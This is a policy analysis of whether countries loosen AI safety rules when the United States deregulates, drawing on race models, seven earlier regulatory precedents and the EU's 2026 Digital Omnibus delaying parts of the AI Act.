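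Restraint can also spread among rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that when one laboratory slows to the pace that would suit the industry as a whole, its competitors slow only part of the way. Three racing laboratories go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, while a rule binding all of them would extend this to 69 months. These durations are only illustrative, because Gan takes the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

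### Does a country that is behind have reason to loosen?

A country with no chance of winning gives up safety for nothing if it joins the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Most countries should fit this description because they have no developer near the frontier.

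It describes China less well. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri takes this as a reason not to deregulate, because a government would be giving up lasting protection for a lead of a few months. But in these models, racing is most tempting when the gap is narrow, because a little less caution can decide who wins. Abiri's figures undermine the claim that deregulation produces a durable lead, but a close rival still has an incentive to try.

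Ideas also spread from the leader to the follower. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress this way. Even if the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. A follower can therefore gain from faster American development without changing its own rules. The leader could pause briefly without losing its lead, but some rules that make its own development safer would raise the world's risk if the follower kept racing.

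Experiments on how people behave in such a race are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or choose unsafe development, advance one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

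Players took no fewer risks when the limit was 90% than when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, or when they had fallen behind. This fits a positive reaction slope and suggests that a country just behind the leader might loosen its rules out of fear, even where a calmer assessment would favour caution. However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment didn't test how people respond when someone else's recklessness endangers them.

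### When safety helps a developer compete

Some safety work makes a product easier to sell. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice loses business to other agencies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several such firms that all use one supplier's AI model. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits, because each gains customers by having fewer accidents than the others. The supplier may invest too little, because part of the benefit goes to the firms.

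Firms may even do more than the law requires if, as in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), work on safety makes it cheaper to improve performance and vice versa. Repealing the rule wouldn't make such a firm less careful, so a foreign rival would see no advantage to match.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult its clients, but it has less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone make a virus, because the victims would mostly be other people. So market pressure is weakest for the risks that frontier rules are meant to address.

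### Can a rival's laxity be a reason to tighten?

The model of competition for investment gave a reaction slope of k/(c + k), where k was B's loss from being out of line with A and c was how fast the domestic cost of a rule rose. It left out harm from abroad. Suppose now that lax rules in either country add to a danger that threatens both, and that B loses

(h/2)·(M − s_A − s_B)²

Here M is the combined strictness at which the danger would disappear, and h is how fast each further bit of laxity adds to the damage. B's best standard becomes

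s_B = (b + h·M + (k − h)·s_A)/(c + k + h)

and the reaction slope is (k − h)/(c + k + h). With c = 1 and k = 1, it is 0.5 when there is no shared harm (h = 0), zero at h = 1, and −0.4 at h = 3. B follows A down if it mostly fears losing business, and tightens if it mostly fears the shared danger.

B will respond to laxer rules in A with stricter rules of its own (a negative slope) only if B's precautions can make up for A's lack of them. That could hold for accidents that become harder to contain as they multiply. It fails if a single reckless developer anywhere can cause the whole disaster, because stricter rules would then slow B's companies without making B any safer. If each accident adds a fixed amount of damage regardless of how many others occur, A's laxity makes B worse off but doesn't change which standard is best for B.

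Another argument for restraint, from *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it. A country that slows down while its rival speeds up may preserve some of that time for its own researchers. But by the same argument, safety research still has to keep up with the most capable model, which may now be the rival's.

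Defensive rules are easier to justify. A government worried about lax American developers can require hospitals to test foreign models before using them, banks to strengthen their computer security, or DNA suppliers to screen their orders. These rules don't slow the country's own frontier developers, if it has any, and they become more valuable as foreign models become less safe. DNA screening also still applies when someone downloads a model despite a ban on its sale.

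### Which rules should respond?

A contest for supremacy gives a government a reason to relax a rule only if the rule slows the race and the country has a developer that might win.

| Kind of rule | Does it slow the country's own frontier developers? | Expected response when the leader loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection, such as rules on AI in hiring or credit | Hardly | Little or none |
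| Labels on AI-generated content | No | None |
| Safety tests for frontier models | A little, if the release has to wait for them | Slight loosening by a close rival, or tightening by countries that mainly use foreign models |
| Limits on how fast or how far companies develop AI | Yes | Loosening by a close rival, little change elsewhere |
| Defences against misuse of foreign models | No | Tightening |

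Rules on hiring and credit affect how employers and banks use a model after its developer has trained it. Governments also have domestic reasons to keep these rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, people on average preferred safety to innovation whatever the AI was used for, and support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

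Frontier tests are harder to classify. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, audits barely affect the race, because each company still has as much to gain from speed as before. Such tests would therefore do little to slow development, but a government would also give up little by keeping them after a rival drops its own. But a test that a company must pass before release is closer to a limit on development, especially if failing it could delay a model for months.

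The models most clearly predict that a close rival will follow when the leader lifts limits on AI development, and China is the obvious candidate. But few governments had adopted such limits by January 2025, so others had little to repeal.

Politicians don't always distinguish rules that slow AI training from rules that don't, or countries in the race from countries outside it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already warn of losing ground to competitors. A minister can make the same argument against a labelling rule that has no effect on how fast anyone trains a model. Governments outside the race may then cite it to loosen consumer rules, with no prospect of gaining anything in return.

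## What happened when the United States loosened or left rules before?

Models of an AI race can show which rules a rival has reason to drop, but not what governments do in practice. Seven episodes outside AI offer some evidence of that. In each, Washington dropped a rule, stalled on one or abandoned an agreement, and other governments had to decide whether to change their own rules. These are well-known cases picked for their resemblance to the present one, so they can suggest explanations but can't show how often governments respond in a particular way.

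### Stockbrokers' commissions

Members of the New York Stock Exchange used to charge fixed minimum commissions, so a pension fund couldn't shop around for a cheaper broker. American regulators ended the fixed minimums on 1 May 1975, which Goldman Sachs' *1986 Big Bang* calls "May Day".

London's exchange kept fixed commissions for more than eleven years after New York abolished them. It had set minimum commissions on most British securities since 1912. In 1979 Britain's competition authority challenged the exchange's rule book in court, and the exchange then refused to consider any reform that might weaken its defence. The government settled in July 1983, exempting the exchange from the competition law in return for a promise to abolish fixed commissions by the end of 1986. They ended on 27 October 1986, the day of the "Big Bang".

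London was partly following New York. The Bank of England's *Change in The Stock Exchange and regulation of the City* (1985) cites New York's negotiated commissions as an example of the freer competition that London firms faced. The main market for a handful of British companies' shares had already moved to the United States. But American trading made up only about 7% of turnover in the 100 leading British shares, and the Bank attributed that to American investors rather than to British investors avoiding London's charges. Nigel Lawson, the finance minister, said in his 1986 Budget speech that the change was "essential if London is to compete successfully against New York and Tokyo", according to City AM's *On this day*. Tokyo, however, kept fixed commissions until 1999.

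Bellringer and Michie (2014), in *Big Bang in the City of London*, examined records from the time and doubt that either the ministers or the exchange intended the revolution they later took credit for. They give more weight to long-term pressure on the London market, the Bank of England's own efforts and a chain reaction that the Bank described in 1985. The exchange decided that without fixed commissions it could no longer keep brokers separate from the dealers who held shares. Firms doing both jobs needed more capital, so the exchange also had to let outsiders own them.

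Britain followed New York in loosening rules on prices, late and partly for domestic reasons, but at the same time it tightened its rules on how firms treated customers. The new conglomerates would have more conflicts of interest, and the Bank of England wrote that this strengthened the push for a law requiring every investment business to be authorised.

### Air fares and routes

European governments took even longer to follow American airline deregulation. Until 1978 a federal board decided which airlines could fly between American cities and what they could charge. President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its safety rules.

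In Europe, governments shared out international routes among their national airlines. By 1983, five years after the American law, European ministers had agreed on little more than a directive that opened some flights between regional airports. Britain and the Netherlands freed flights between their countries in 1984. The European Community then passed three packages of laws, in 1987, 1990 and 1992. The last let airlines set their own fares and fly between any two member states from 1993, and opened domestic routes to airlines from other member states in 1997.

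Competition for business can't explain much of this, because cheaper flights within the United States were no substitute for a flight from Paris to Rome. Learning is a more plausible explanation, since European officials could see that American fares had fallen and new airlines had entered the market. They also had other reasons to act, including the plan for a single European market and a 1986 ruling by the European Court of Justice that competition law applied to air fares. The American example probably helped those who already wanted reform, but nobody can say how much later Europe would have acted without it.

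These two older cases are poor guides to what happens when a country loosens safety rules. Fixed commissions and reserved routes protected brokers and airlines from cheaper rivals, so customers stood to gain when those protections ended. The United States did not relax its aviation safety rules in 1978, so other countries had no such change to copy.

### Bank capital

Bank capital rules are a better comparison because they exist to prevent a disaster. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators from the main financial centres agreed on new capital standards called Basel III. American regulators proposed a strict version of the final part in July 2023, but the banks campaigned against it and the regulators never finished it. For most of the period, Washington had not acted, but it had not repealed anything either.

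Britain and the EU reacted to the uncertainty within about a year:

- In mid-2024 the EU postponed its new market-risk rules, which cover losses on what banks trade, by a year to January 2026. Investment Executive reported that policymakers cited American delays.
- In September 2024 Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, put back its whole package by six months, partly because of other countries' timetables. On 17 January 2025 it added a year, to January 2027, to allow "greater clarity to emerge" about American plans. It also cited competitiveness and growth.
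- In June 2025 the EU postponed its market-risk rules again, to January 2027.
- In July 2025 Britain moved part of its market-risk rules, on banks' use of their own models, to 2028. IFR's *UK delays start of key capital reforms by a year* (2025) links this to the American delay too.

All the delays up to January 2025 came before Trump returned to office, so they can't be a response to the second Trump administration.

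EU law lets the EU respond to looser rules abroad by loosening its own, but only for banks' market-risk standards. When the EU adopted its banking rules in 2024, it told the Commission to monitor how other countries applied these standards, and let it postpone or temporarily soften the EU's version if theirs differed too much. The European Commission (2024) says this is because banks "can easily compete" across borders in wholesale markets.

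The Commission denied that it was lowering standards. "The EU shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom," its financial services commissioner said in the European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (2025). That is fair for the rest of Basel III, which had mostly applied in the EU since January 2025, but harder to accept for market risk, where the Commission first delayed the rules to wait for Washington and then began to weaken them. By June 2026 it had used up its right to postpone, so it adopted three years of relief instead, to begin in January 2027 unless the Parliament or the member states objected. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes a multiplier that offsets the extra capital affected banks would need under the new rules. Wilkes (2026), in *European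 Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reports that the Commission also intends to rewrite the market-risk rules permanently, to keep a level playing field with the United States.

The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) announced a new US proposal in March that would complete Basel III but modestly reduce the capital banks must hold overall. Britain had already published its final rules in January, keeping 2027 as the start date except for the rules on banks' own models. Each time it delayed the start, it shortened the transition, so the date for full implementation remained 1 January 2030.

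Other governments didn't wait for the United States. *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*, from ORX, an association of banks and insurers that studies operational risk, lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Africa and Switzerland as ahead of Britain on the operational-risk rules. Switzerland also brought in the market-risk rules on time in January 2025, although its largest bank, UBS, competes with American banks everywhere. American delay made postponement tempting, but a government with a great deal to lose could still go ahead on schedule.

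Of the seven cases, this is the clearest example of others following the United States. The officials cited the American delay in writing when they acted, and the EU gave way on the rules where it thought competition was strongest. Some officials may have wanted lighter rules anyway and used the delay as an excuse.

### The Paris climate agreement

Other governments continued to act on climate when the United States twice withdrew from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries set their own targets for greenhouse gases. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the treaty's notice period delayed it until November 2020, and the United States rejoined under President Biden three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the formal notice.

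No other country left the Paris Agreement after the United States first announced its withdrawal. Nicaragua and Syria joined within months. In 2020 the EU raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 40% to at least 55%, and China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060. Brazil came closest to following the United States. Jair Bolsonaro talked of leaving during his 2018 campaign, and Brazil withdrew its offer to host the 2019 climate conference, but it stayed in the agreement. No other government gave notice to leave during 2025 either. That November, EU ministers agreed to cut emissions by 90% by 2040, though they allowed countries to meet part of the target by buying carbon credits from abroad.

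Other governments stayed in the Paris Agreement when the United States withdrew, but this is a weak test of how far they will resist following its lead, because staying required little of them. The treaty lets each country set its own target and has no penalty for missing it, so a government that wanted to burn more coal didn't have to leave. A count of withdrawals would also miss any governments that stayed in but did less at home.

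The EU not only stayed but also found a way to protect its manufacturers from competitors under laxer rules. It already had a market in emission permits and companies that earned money from clean energy. A 2023 law makes importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the emissions from making them, starting with goods imported in 2026. If a carbon price makes European steel more expensive, the charge removes much of the foreign producer's advantage in the European market. It doesn't help European companies selling elsewhere, but it weakens the usual reason for loosening rules when a rival does.

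### Chemicals

The United States left a weak chemicals law mostly unchanged. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without new tests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict one only after showing that it posed an unreasonable risk and that no less burdensome measure would be enough. In 1989 the EPA tried to ban most products containing asbestos, but a court threw out most of the ban in 1991. The agency didn't ban another existing chemical under the law for the next quarter century.

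Europe had at first followed the United States in tightening its rules. Its 1979 directive, partly a response to the American law, made companies notify regulators of new chemicals. The court's 1991 decision did not prompt a comparable loosening in Europe. The European Commission proposed a stricter chemicals law, REACH, in 2003, and the EU adopted it in December 2006 over the objections of the American government and chemical industry. Companies must register both new and existing chemicals that they produce or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year.

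South Korea passed a similar law in 2013. In 2016 Congress strengthened the American law and told the EPA to review chemicals already on the market. So the two sides first moved apart, then partly converged on stricter rules.

There is little sign that lax American rules caused the EU to tighten its own. European regulators had reason enough to do so because they had been struggling to assess old chemicals under their earlier laws. The EU didn't need American agreement, because any company that wanted to sell chemicals in Europe had to register them there. More recently the EU has slowed down. The Commission promised a revision of REACH for 2022 and still hadn't proposed one at the end of 2025.

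### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax shows that a rule can survive an American exit, though with a gap in its coverage. In 2021 more than 135 governments agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. The EU adopted a law to implement the deal in 2022 and Britain did so in 2023, but Congress never did. On his first day back in office, Trump issued an order declaring that the deal had "no force or effect" in the United States (quoted in Albany Advertiser's *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries*, 2026).

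The agreement's design gives countries a reason to keep it even if others leave. Suppose that a French company earns €100 million in a tax haven that charges 5%. The haven can add a top-up tax of €10 million to bring the rate to 15%. If it doesn't, France collects the €10 million instead, and if France won't, other countries where the company operates can. The company pays €15 million either way, so the haven gains nothing by staying cheap. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls from the tax, according to Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*

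Washington objected to foreign governments collecting the top-up tax on profits that American companies earned elsewhere. Congress was considering a clause, section 899, that would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes it saw as unfair. On 28 June 2025 the G7 (2025) announced a shared understanding that American groups would be exempt from the two backstop taxes, and called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to it. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) says 147 jurisdictions then accepted a package built around the exemption, which took effect in January 2026.

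Other countries kept the global minimum tax for their own companies, and they can still top up what American companies pay on profits earned inside their borders. But they can no longer tax an American company for profits it keeps in a tax haven. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, explain why America's own minimum tax doesn't fully replace that power. In their example, a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in one and nothing in the other. A 15% minimum applied country by country costs it another $15. The American system pools the two countries, so the company has paid $20 on $200 and would owe only $10 more even at the same 15% rate, and the actual American rate is lower.

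The exemption lets havens attract American companies with low taxes again. If a haven dropped its top-up tax, those companies would save money, because no other government could use the backstops to collect it. But the haven would still lose revenue on French and Japanese companies, whose tax would go to other governments, so it has less incentive to offer low taxes than it had before the agreement. The package also treats some tax incentives more generously for companies from every country. Milin and Georges, who work for a coalition that campaigns against tax avoidance, warn that companies could exploit the gaps this leaves, but they still preferred the compromise to abandoning the tax.

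Other countries were still putting the global minimum tax agreement into law in September 2026, despite fears that it would collapse, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. Governments gave in to a threat over American companies but didn't copy the American withdrawal.

### Foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. For twenty years few other countries had anything similar, and American exporters complained that European rivals could pay bribes they couldn't. Such rules spread widely only after the US government pressed other rich countries to act, and they signed a convention against foreign bribery in 1997.

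On 10 February 2025 Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for a 180-day review, arguing that the law put American companies at a disadvantage. On 20 March, prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption taskforce. The Justice Department issued narrower guidelines in June and resumed enforcement.

The written record supports the British denial that the taskforce was a rebuke to the United States, although the timing makes it look like one. King & Spalding's *Anti-Bribery and Anti-Corruption Enforcement in the US, UK and Europe Post-FCPA Pause*, a law firm briefing that remarks on the timing, quotes Nick Ephgrave, who ran Britain's Serious Fraud Office, as saying that the taskforce was "in no way a reaction to" the American pause. He had diplomatic reasons to say so, since his office needs American prosecutors for large cases, such as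 the one in which Britain, France and the United States secured a $3.9 billion settlement from Airbus in 2020. But the founding statement, the Serious Fraud Office's *International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce* (2025), doesn't mention the United States. France's chief financial prosecutor described the taskforce as the product of ten years of cooperation, and the British had worked with the Swiss on 20 cases in five years, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *UK, France and Switzerland announce new alliance to tackle bribery and corruption* (2025).

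Members of the taskforce promised to share strategy and propose joint work on cases, but it changed no law. All three countries kept laws that cover bribery abroad when it has a link to the prosecuting country, so an American company with a London office could still face a British prosecution. The real test of a backlash is whether the three countries now prosecute more cases than they otherwise would have, and such cases take years.

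### What separates the cases?

| Case | What others did within about five years | Outcome | Can business move? | Does laxity harm outsiders? | Large rival market? | Did others have rules in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' commissions, 1975 | London kept its fixed charges until 1986 | Downward convergence, late | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Air fares and routes, 1978 | Europe opened a few regional routes, then liberalised from 1987 to 1997 | Downward convergence, late | Hardly | No | No, split by country | Yes |
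| Bank capital, from 2023 | EU and UK delayed some rules, and the EU softened some | Downward convergence in part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Paris Agreement, 2017 and 2025 | Nobody left, and some raised their targets | Divergence | Some industries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemicals, 1991 | EU kept its rules, then adopted REACH in 2006 | Divergence, then partial upward convergence | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
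| Minimum tax, 2025 | Exempted American groups and kept the tax | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign bribery, 2025 | Kept their laws and cooperated more closely | Mixed | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The usual theory, that governments follow U.S. deregulation when business can move abroad, fits share trading and banking but not airlines. Europe deregulated its airlines too, although routes can't relocate. Profits are very easy to move, yet most governments kept the minimum tax. They had removed much of the reward for moving profits by agreeing that if one country didn't collect the tax, another would. Mobility seems to matter less when governments can still charge businesses that move, as the EU also does with its border charge on carbon.

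Harm to foreigners better explains when other countries kept their rules. When New York brokers cut their fees, the only people in London who lost out were brokers. In the four cases where other countries mostly kept their rules, a lax country harmed foreigners through warming, toxic products, lost tax revenue or corrupt officials. Bank capital is the exception. A weak American bank can bring down European ones, but European regulators worried more about losing trading business, at least for the part of the rules where competition was fiercest.

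The cases divide in exactly the same way by whether there was a large rival market, so the table can't show which of the two factors matters. The stock exchanges offer one small clue. Goldman Sachs describes Tokyo's exchange as twice as big as London's in the 1980s, and Tokyo kept fixed commissions 13 years longer. This fits Drezner's argument that only the largest markets can keep their own rules, but Japan's finance ministry also had strong domestic reasons to protect its brokers.

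Whether rules were already in force doesn't separate the groups, since London's commissions and Europe's airline agreements were decades old when they were abolished. But it may affect how quickly governments follow, because no foreign government in these cases repealed a working rule within five years of the American move. Under Basel III, the EU kept the rules that already applied and postponed only rules that had not yet taken effect. This comparison is more useful than most because the government, the industry and the years are the same, but two other factors could explain the result. The Commission had legal power to delay only the market-risk rules, and those rules also cover the business in which EU banks compete most directly with American ones.

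All of this is weak evidence. A column of the table filled in by coin toss would have a one in 16 chance of matching the outcomes as well as harm to outsiders does, with no more than one mistake. Two of the columns are identical, which leaves three different patterns, and the chance that at least one would fit that well by luck is about 18%. Several entries are also judgement calls. For example, calling the airline market "split" is defensible, but someone else might call it "large".

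The three followers in seven cases also don't show that others follow American deregulation 43% of the time, because cases with followers are more likely to be remembered. People remember the Big Bang because London changed, but an American rule that disappeared unnoticed abroad gets little attention. If Washington loosened 100 rules and other governments followed on only 5, the true rate would be 5%. But if historians wrote about 60% of the cases with followers and 4% of the rest, a reader would find three with followers and about four without, much as in the table. Selection could also make the figure too low, since disputes in which Europe defied America attract attention too. The three withdrawals of early 2025 aren't independent, because the same administration made them within weeks of one another. Their five-year windows also stay open until 2030.

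AI safety rules share most of their traits with bank capital rules. Lax rules in one country can harm people in others, the EU is a large market, and much of its AI law hadn't taken effect when Washington changed course in January 2025. But an AI developer gains less than a bank by leaving, because it must meet European rules to sell in Europe wherever it is based, whereas a bank can book a trade in New York. If the banking precedent holds, the first sign of American influence on the EU would likely be postponed start dates, and officials would mention the United States when explaining the delays.

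## Did the EU loosen its AI rules because of the United States?

The EU postponed part of its AI law in 2026, but its lawmakers didn't cite American policy as a reason, although they had when they postponed some bank capital rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, begins with 47 recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain a law. In these, lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, and never mention the United States.

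Lawmakers may leave out a reason that would embarrass them, as giving in to American threats would have. The officials who delayed the banking rules had less to hide, because EU law expressly let them respond to looser rules abroad. The recitals alone therefore can't show whether the EU loosened its AI rules because of the United States, and we also need to examine which rules it changed, when, and who had asked for the changes.

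The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) dates the final votes to 16 June in the Parliament and 29 June in the Council. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

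### What moved and what stayed

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
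| At least one "sandbox" (a supervised test environment) in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

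For some products, the delay will last beyond December 2027. A high-risk system already on sale when the rules start can generally stay on sale without meeting them until its maker significantly changes the design. If a company launches a program for screening job applications in March 2027, for example, it can keep selling the same design without complying, even after the rules start. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first day. Software makers revise their products often, so many will lose this exemption fairly soon, but a maker of long-lived equipment could keep it for years.

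The EU also trimmed some of the duties themselves:

- Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures that support staff in learning about it.
- Fewer product parts count as high-risk. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is no longer a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger people.
- Machinery leaves most of the AI Act. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's separate machinery law by August 2028.
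- Companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business get some of the relief that smaller ones have, such as simpler technical documentation.
- The Commission can switch off particular high-risk duties for a product if other safety law already protects people at least as well.

The duty to train staff had applied since February 2025, so the EU weakened a rule already in force. No foreign government did that within five years in any of the seven earlier cases. But the rule was minor and hard to enforce.

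Some changes made the Act stricter. The EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can also cover a general image generator if users can easily and repeatedly produce such images with it and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers had to comply by December 2026.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, also gained power. It alone now supervises most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Most of the companies affected are American, and national authorities might have supervised their products less closely.

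### Four explanations

American pressure could have caused the loosening, but so could European worries about competitiveness, delays in preparing for the rules, or lobbying by European companies. Each of these causes would lead the EU to act at different times and make different changes.

| Main cause | When the EU should have acted | What it should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure or example | After January 2025 | The rules that weigh most on American developers, above all those for general-purpose models |
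| Fear of losing competitiveness | From about 2024, and in many fields besides AI | Paperwork, especially for growing European companies |
| Late standards and national authorities | As the deadline approached | Only the dates of the high-risk rules |
| Lobbying by European industry | After companies campaigned for it | Whatever European companies had asked for |

### Were the standards really late?

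The EU's explanation, that the technical standards were late, is partly convincing. A standard turns a vague duty, such as making a system "accurate", into tests that an engineer can run, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, were supposed to finish most of the work on these standards in 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed it up, but still aimed to finish only by the end of 2026, after the high-risk rules were due to start.

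This may help explain why the Commission changed its mind so quickly. In July 2025 its spokesman ruled out any pause. In September Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, still opposed a delay but stressed that standards had to be ready and national authorities in place, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. She proposed the delay in November.

But the Act could have started without the standards. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act's negotiation in the Parliament, points out that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. Her *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* argues that unprepared national governments were an even bigger problem, because the law needs authorities to enforce it. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities. Some may simply have been slow, but others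 may have been in no hurry to enforce a law they disliked, which would make their lateness partly a political choice.

The Commission's original plan matched its explanation for the delay better than the final law does. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Parliament and the Council stopped tying the start to readiness and set those dates as the start. This gave companies certainty, but they will get the full delay even if the standards are ready early.

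The delay in technical standards can't explain the rest of the law. Companies could train their staff without a standard, and the delay didn't require the EU to move machinery into another law or give relief to companies that had outgrown the small-business category.

### Draghi and the fear of falling behind

Those changes make more sense as part of a wider campaign to cut paperwork. In March 2023 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had already promised to reduce companies' reporting duties by a quarter. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind America's. He blamed weak investment and a divided market, among other causes, but also criticised the EU's technology rules as complex and burdensome for young companies. A year later he called for a pause in the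 high-risk rules.

Both the promise and the report came before Trump took office, so American deregulation can't have prompted them. The campaign also extends far beyond AI. Von der Leyen (2026) said in *State of the Union 2026 Address* that the Commission has made 12 omnibus proposals that save companies about €17 billion a year in administrative costs. They cover subjects such as sustainability reporting, which have little to do with American AI policy. In the same speech, she tied her economic programme to Draghi's report.

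The United States may still have contributed to Europe's fear of falling behind. *European AI FOMO* (Bieker and Nolan, 2026) attributes the Commission's new approach to geopolitical uncertainty, worries about competitiveness and security, and a "fear of missing out" on AI. That fear probably grew in 2025, when Washington was promising to remove every obstacle to AI. But Draghi was comparing Europe with the America of 2024, when Biden's AI order was still in force. The gap in investment and company growth that worried him was older than the difference in AI rules, and it would have existed even if Trump had left the American rules alone.

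### What manufacturers won

In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies publicly asked for a two-year delay to both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. On 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. The companies got a 16-month delay for most high-risk uses and none for general-purpose models.

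The influence of European industry is clearest in what the Parliament and the Council added. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have amended two laws, the AI Act and a regulation on aviation safety. The final law also amends the machinery regulation. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* found that the proposal did not change the Act's categories of AI systems, so the narrower definition of a safety component was also added later. Both changes benefit European machine builders and other manufacturers much more than they benefit American AI developers.

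But industry didn't get everything the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to move the duty to promote AI skills from companies to governments, but lawmakers left companies with a weaker version of it. The Commission also wanted to end registration for systems used in high-risk areas that their makers judge to be harmless. Lawmakers kept the registration but shortened the form. They also cut the time allowed for marking AI-generated content from six months to four.

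European lobbying is hard to separate from American lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate influence in Brussels, argues that big technology companies helped shape the EU's retreat on digital rights. American companies lobby in Brussels through their own offices and through associations that also have European members. If Microsoft and Siemens make the same request, officials can grant it without deciding whose it was. An article in Jean Monnet Saar, a European law journal, says the Commission combined a political story about less regulation with complaints it had collected from interested parties in workshops. Organised companies of any nationality can use this process to influence the rules.

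### How much is left for Washington?

The American government said it wanted weaker AI rules in Europe. In April 2025, its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code of practice for general-purpose models. In November, less than two weeks before the Commission published its proposal, the *Financial Times* quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. The official's statement is the best evidence of direct influence, but it shows only that the two sides talked about the Act, not that the EU changed anything as a result.

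American pressure does not explain the EU's changes well. The EU published the code that Washington had opposed, started the rules for AI models on time and gave the AI Office more power over the companies that the American government was defending. It also added the ban on sexual images after a scandal over X's chatbot Grok, while Washington was accusing European regulators of censoring American platforms. The delay to the high-risk rules does benefit American companies that sell hiring and credit software in Europe, but it also benefits their European competitors.

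The votes don't look like a concession to Washington either. Even if the Commission had wanted to please Washington, it needed a majority in the Parliament and the support of most national governments to pass the Omnibus. The Parliament had suspended work on the American trade deal because of the dispute over Greenland. Two months later, on 26 March, it adopted its amendments to the Omnibus, which its final position replaced in June (European Parliament, 2026). It wanted to postpone the high-risk rules even though it was prepared to defy the United States over trade.

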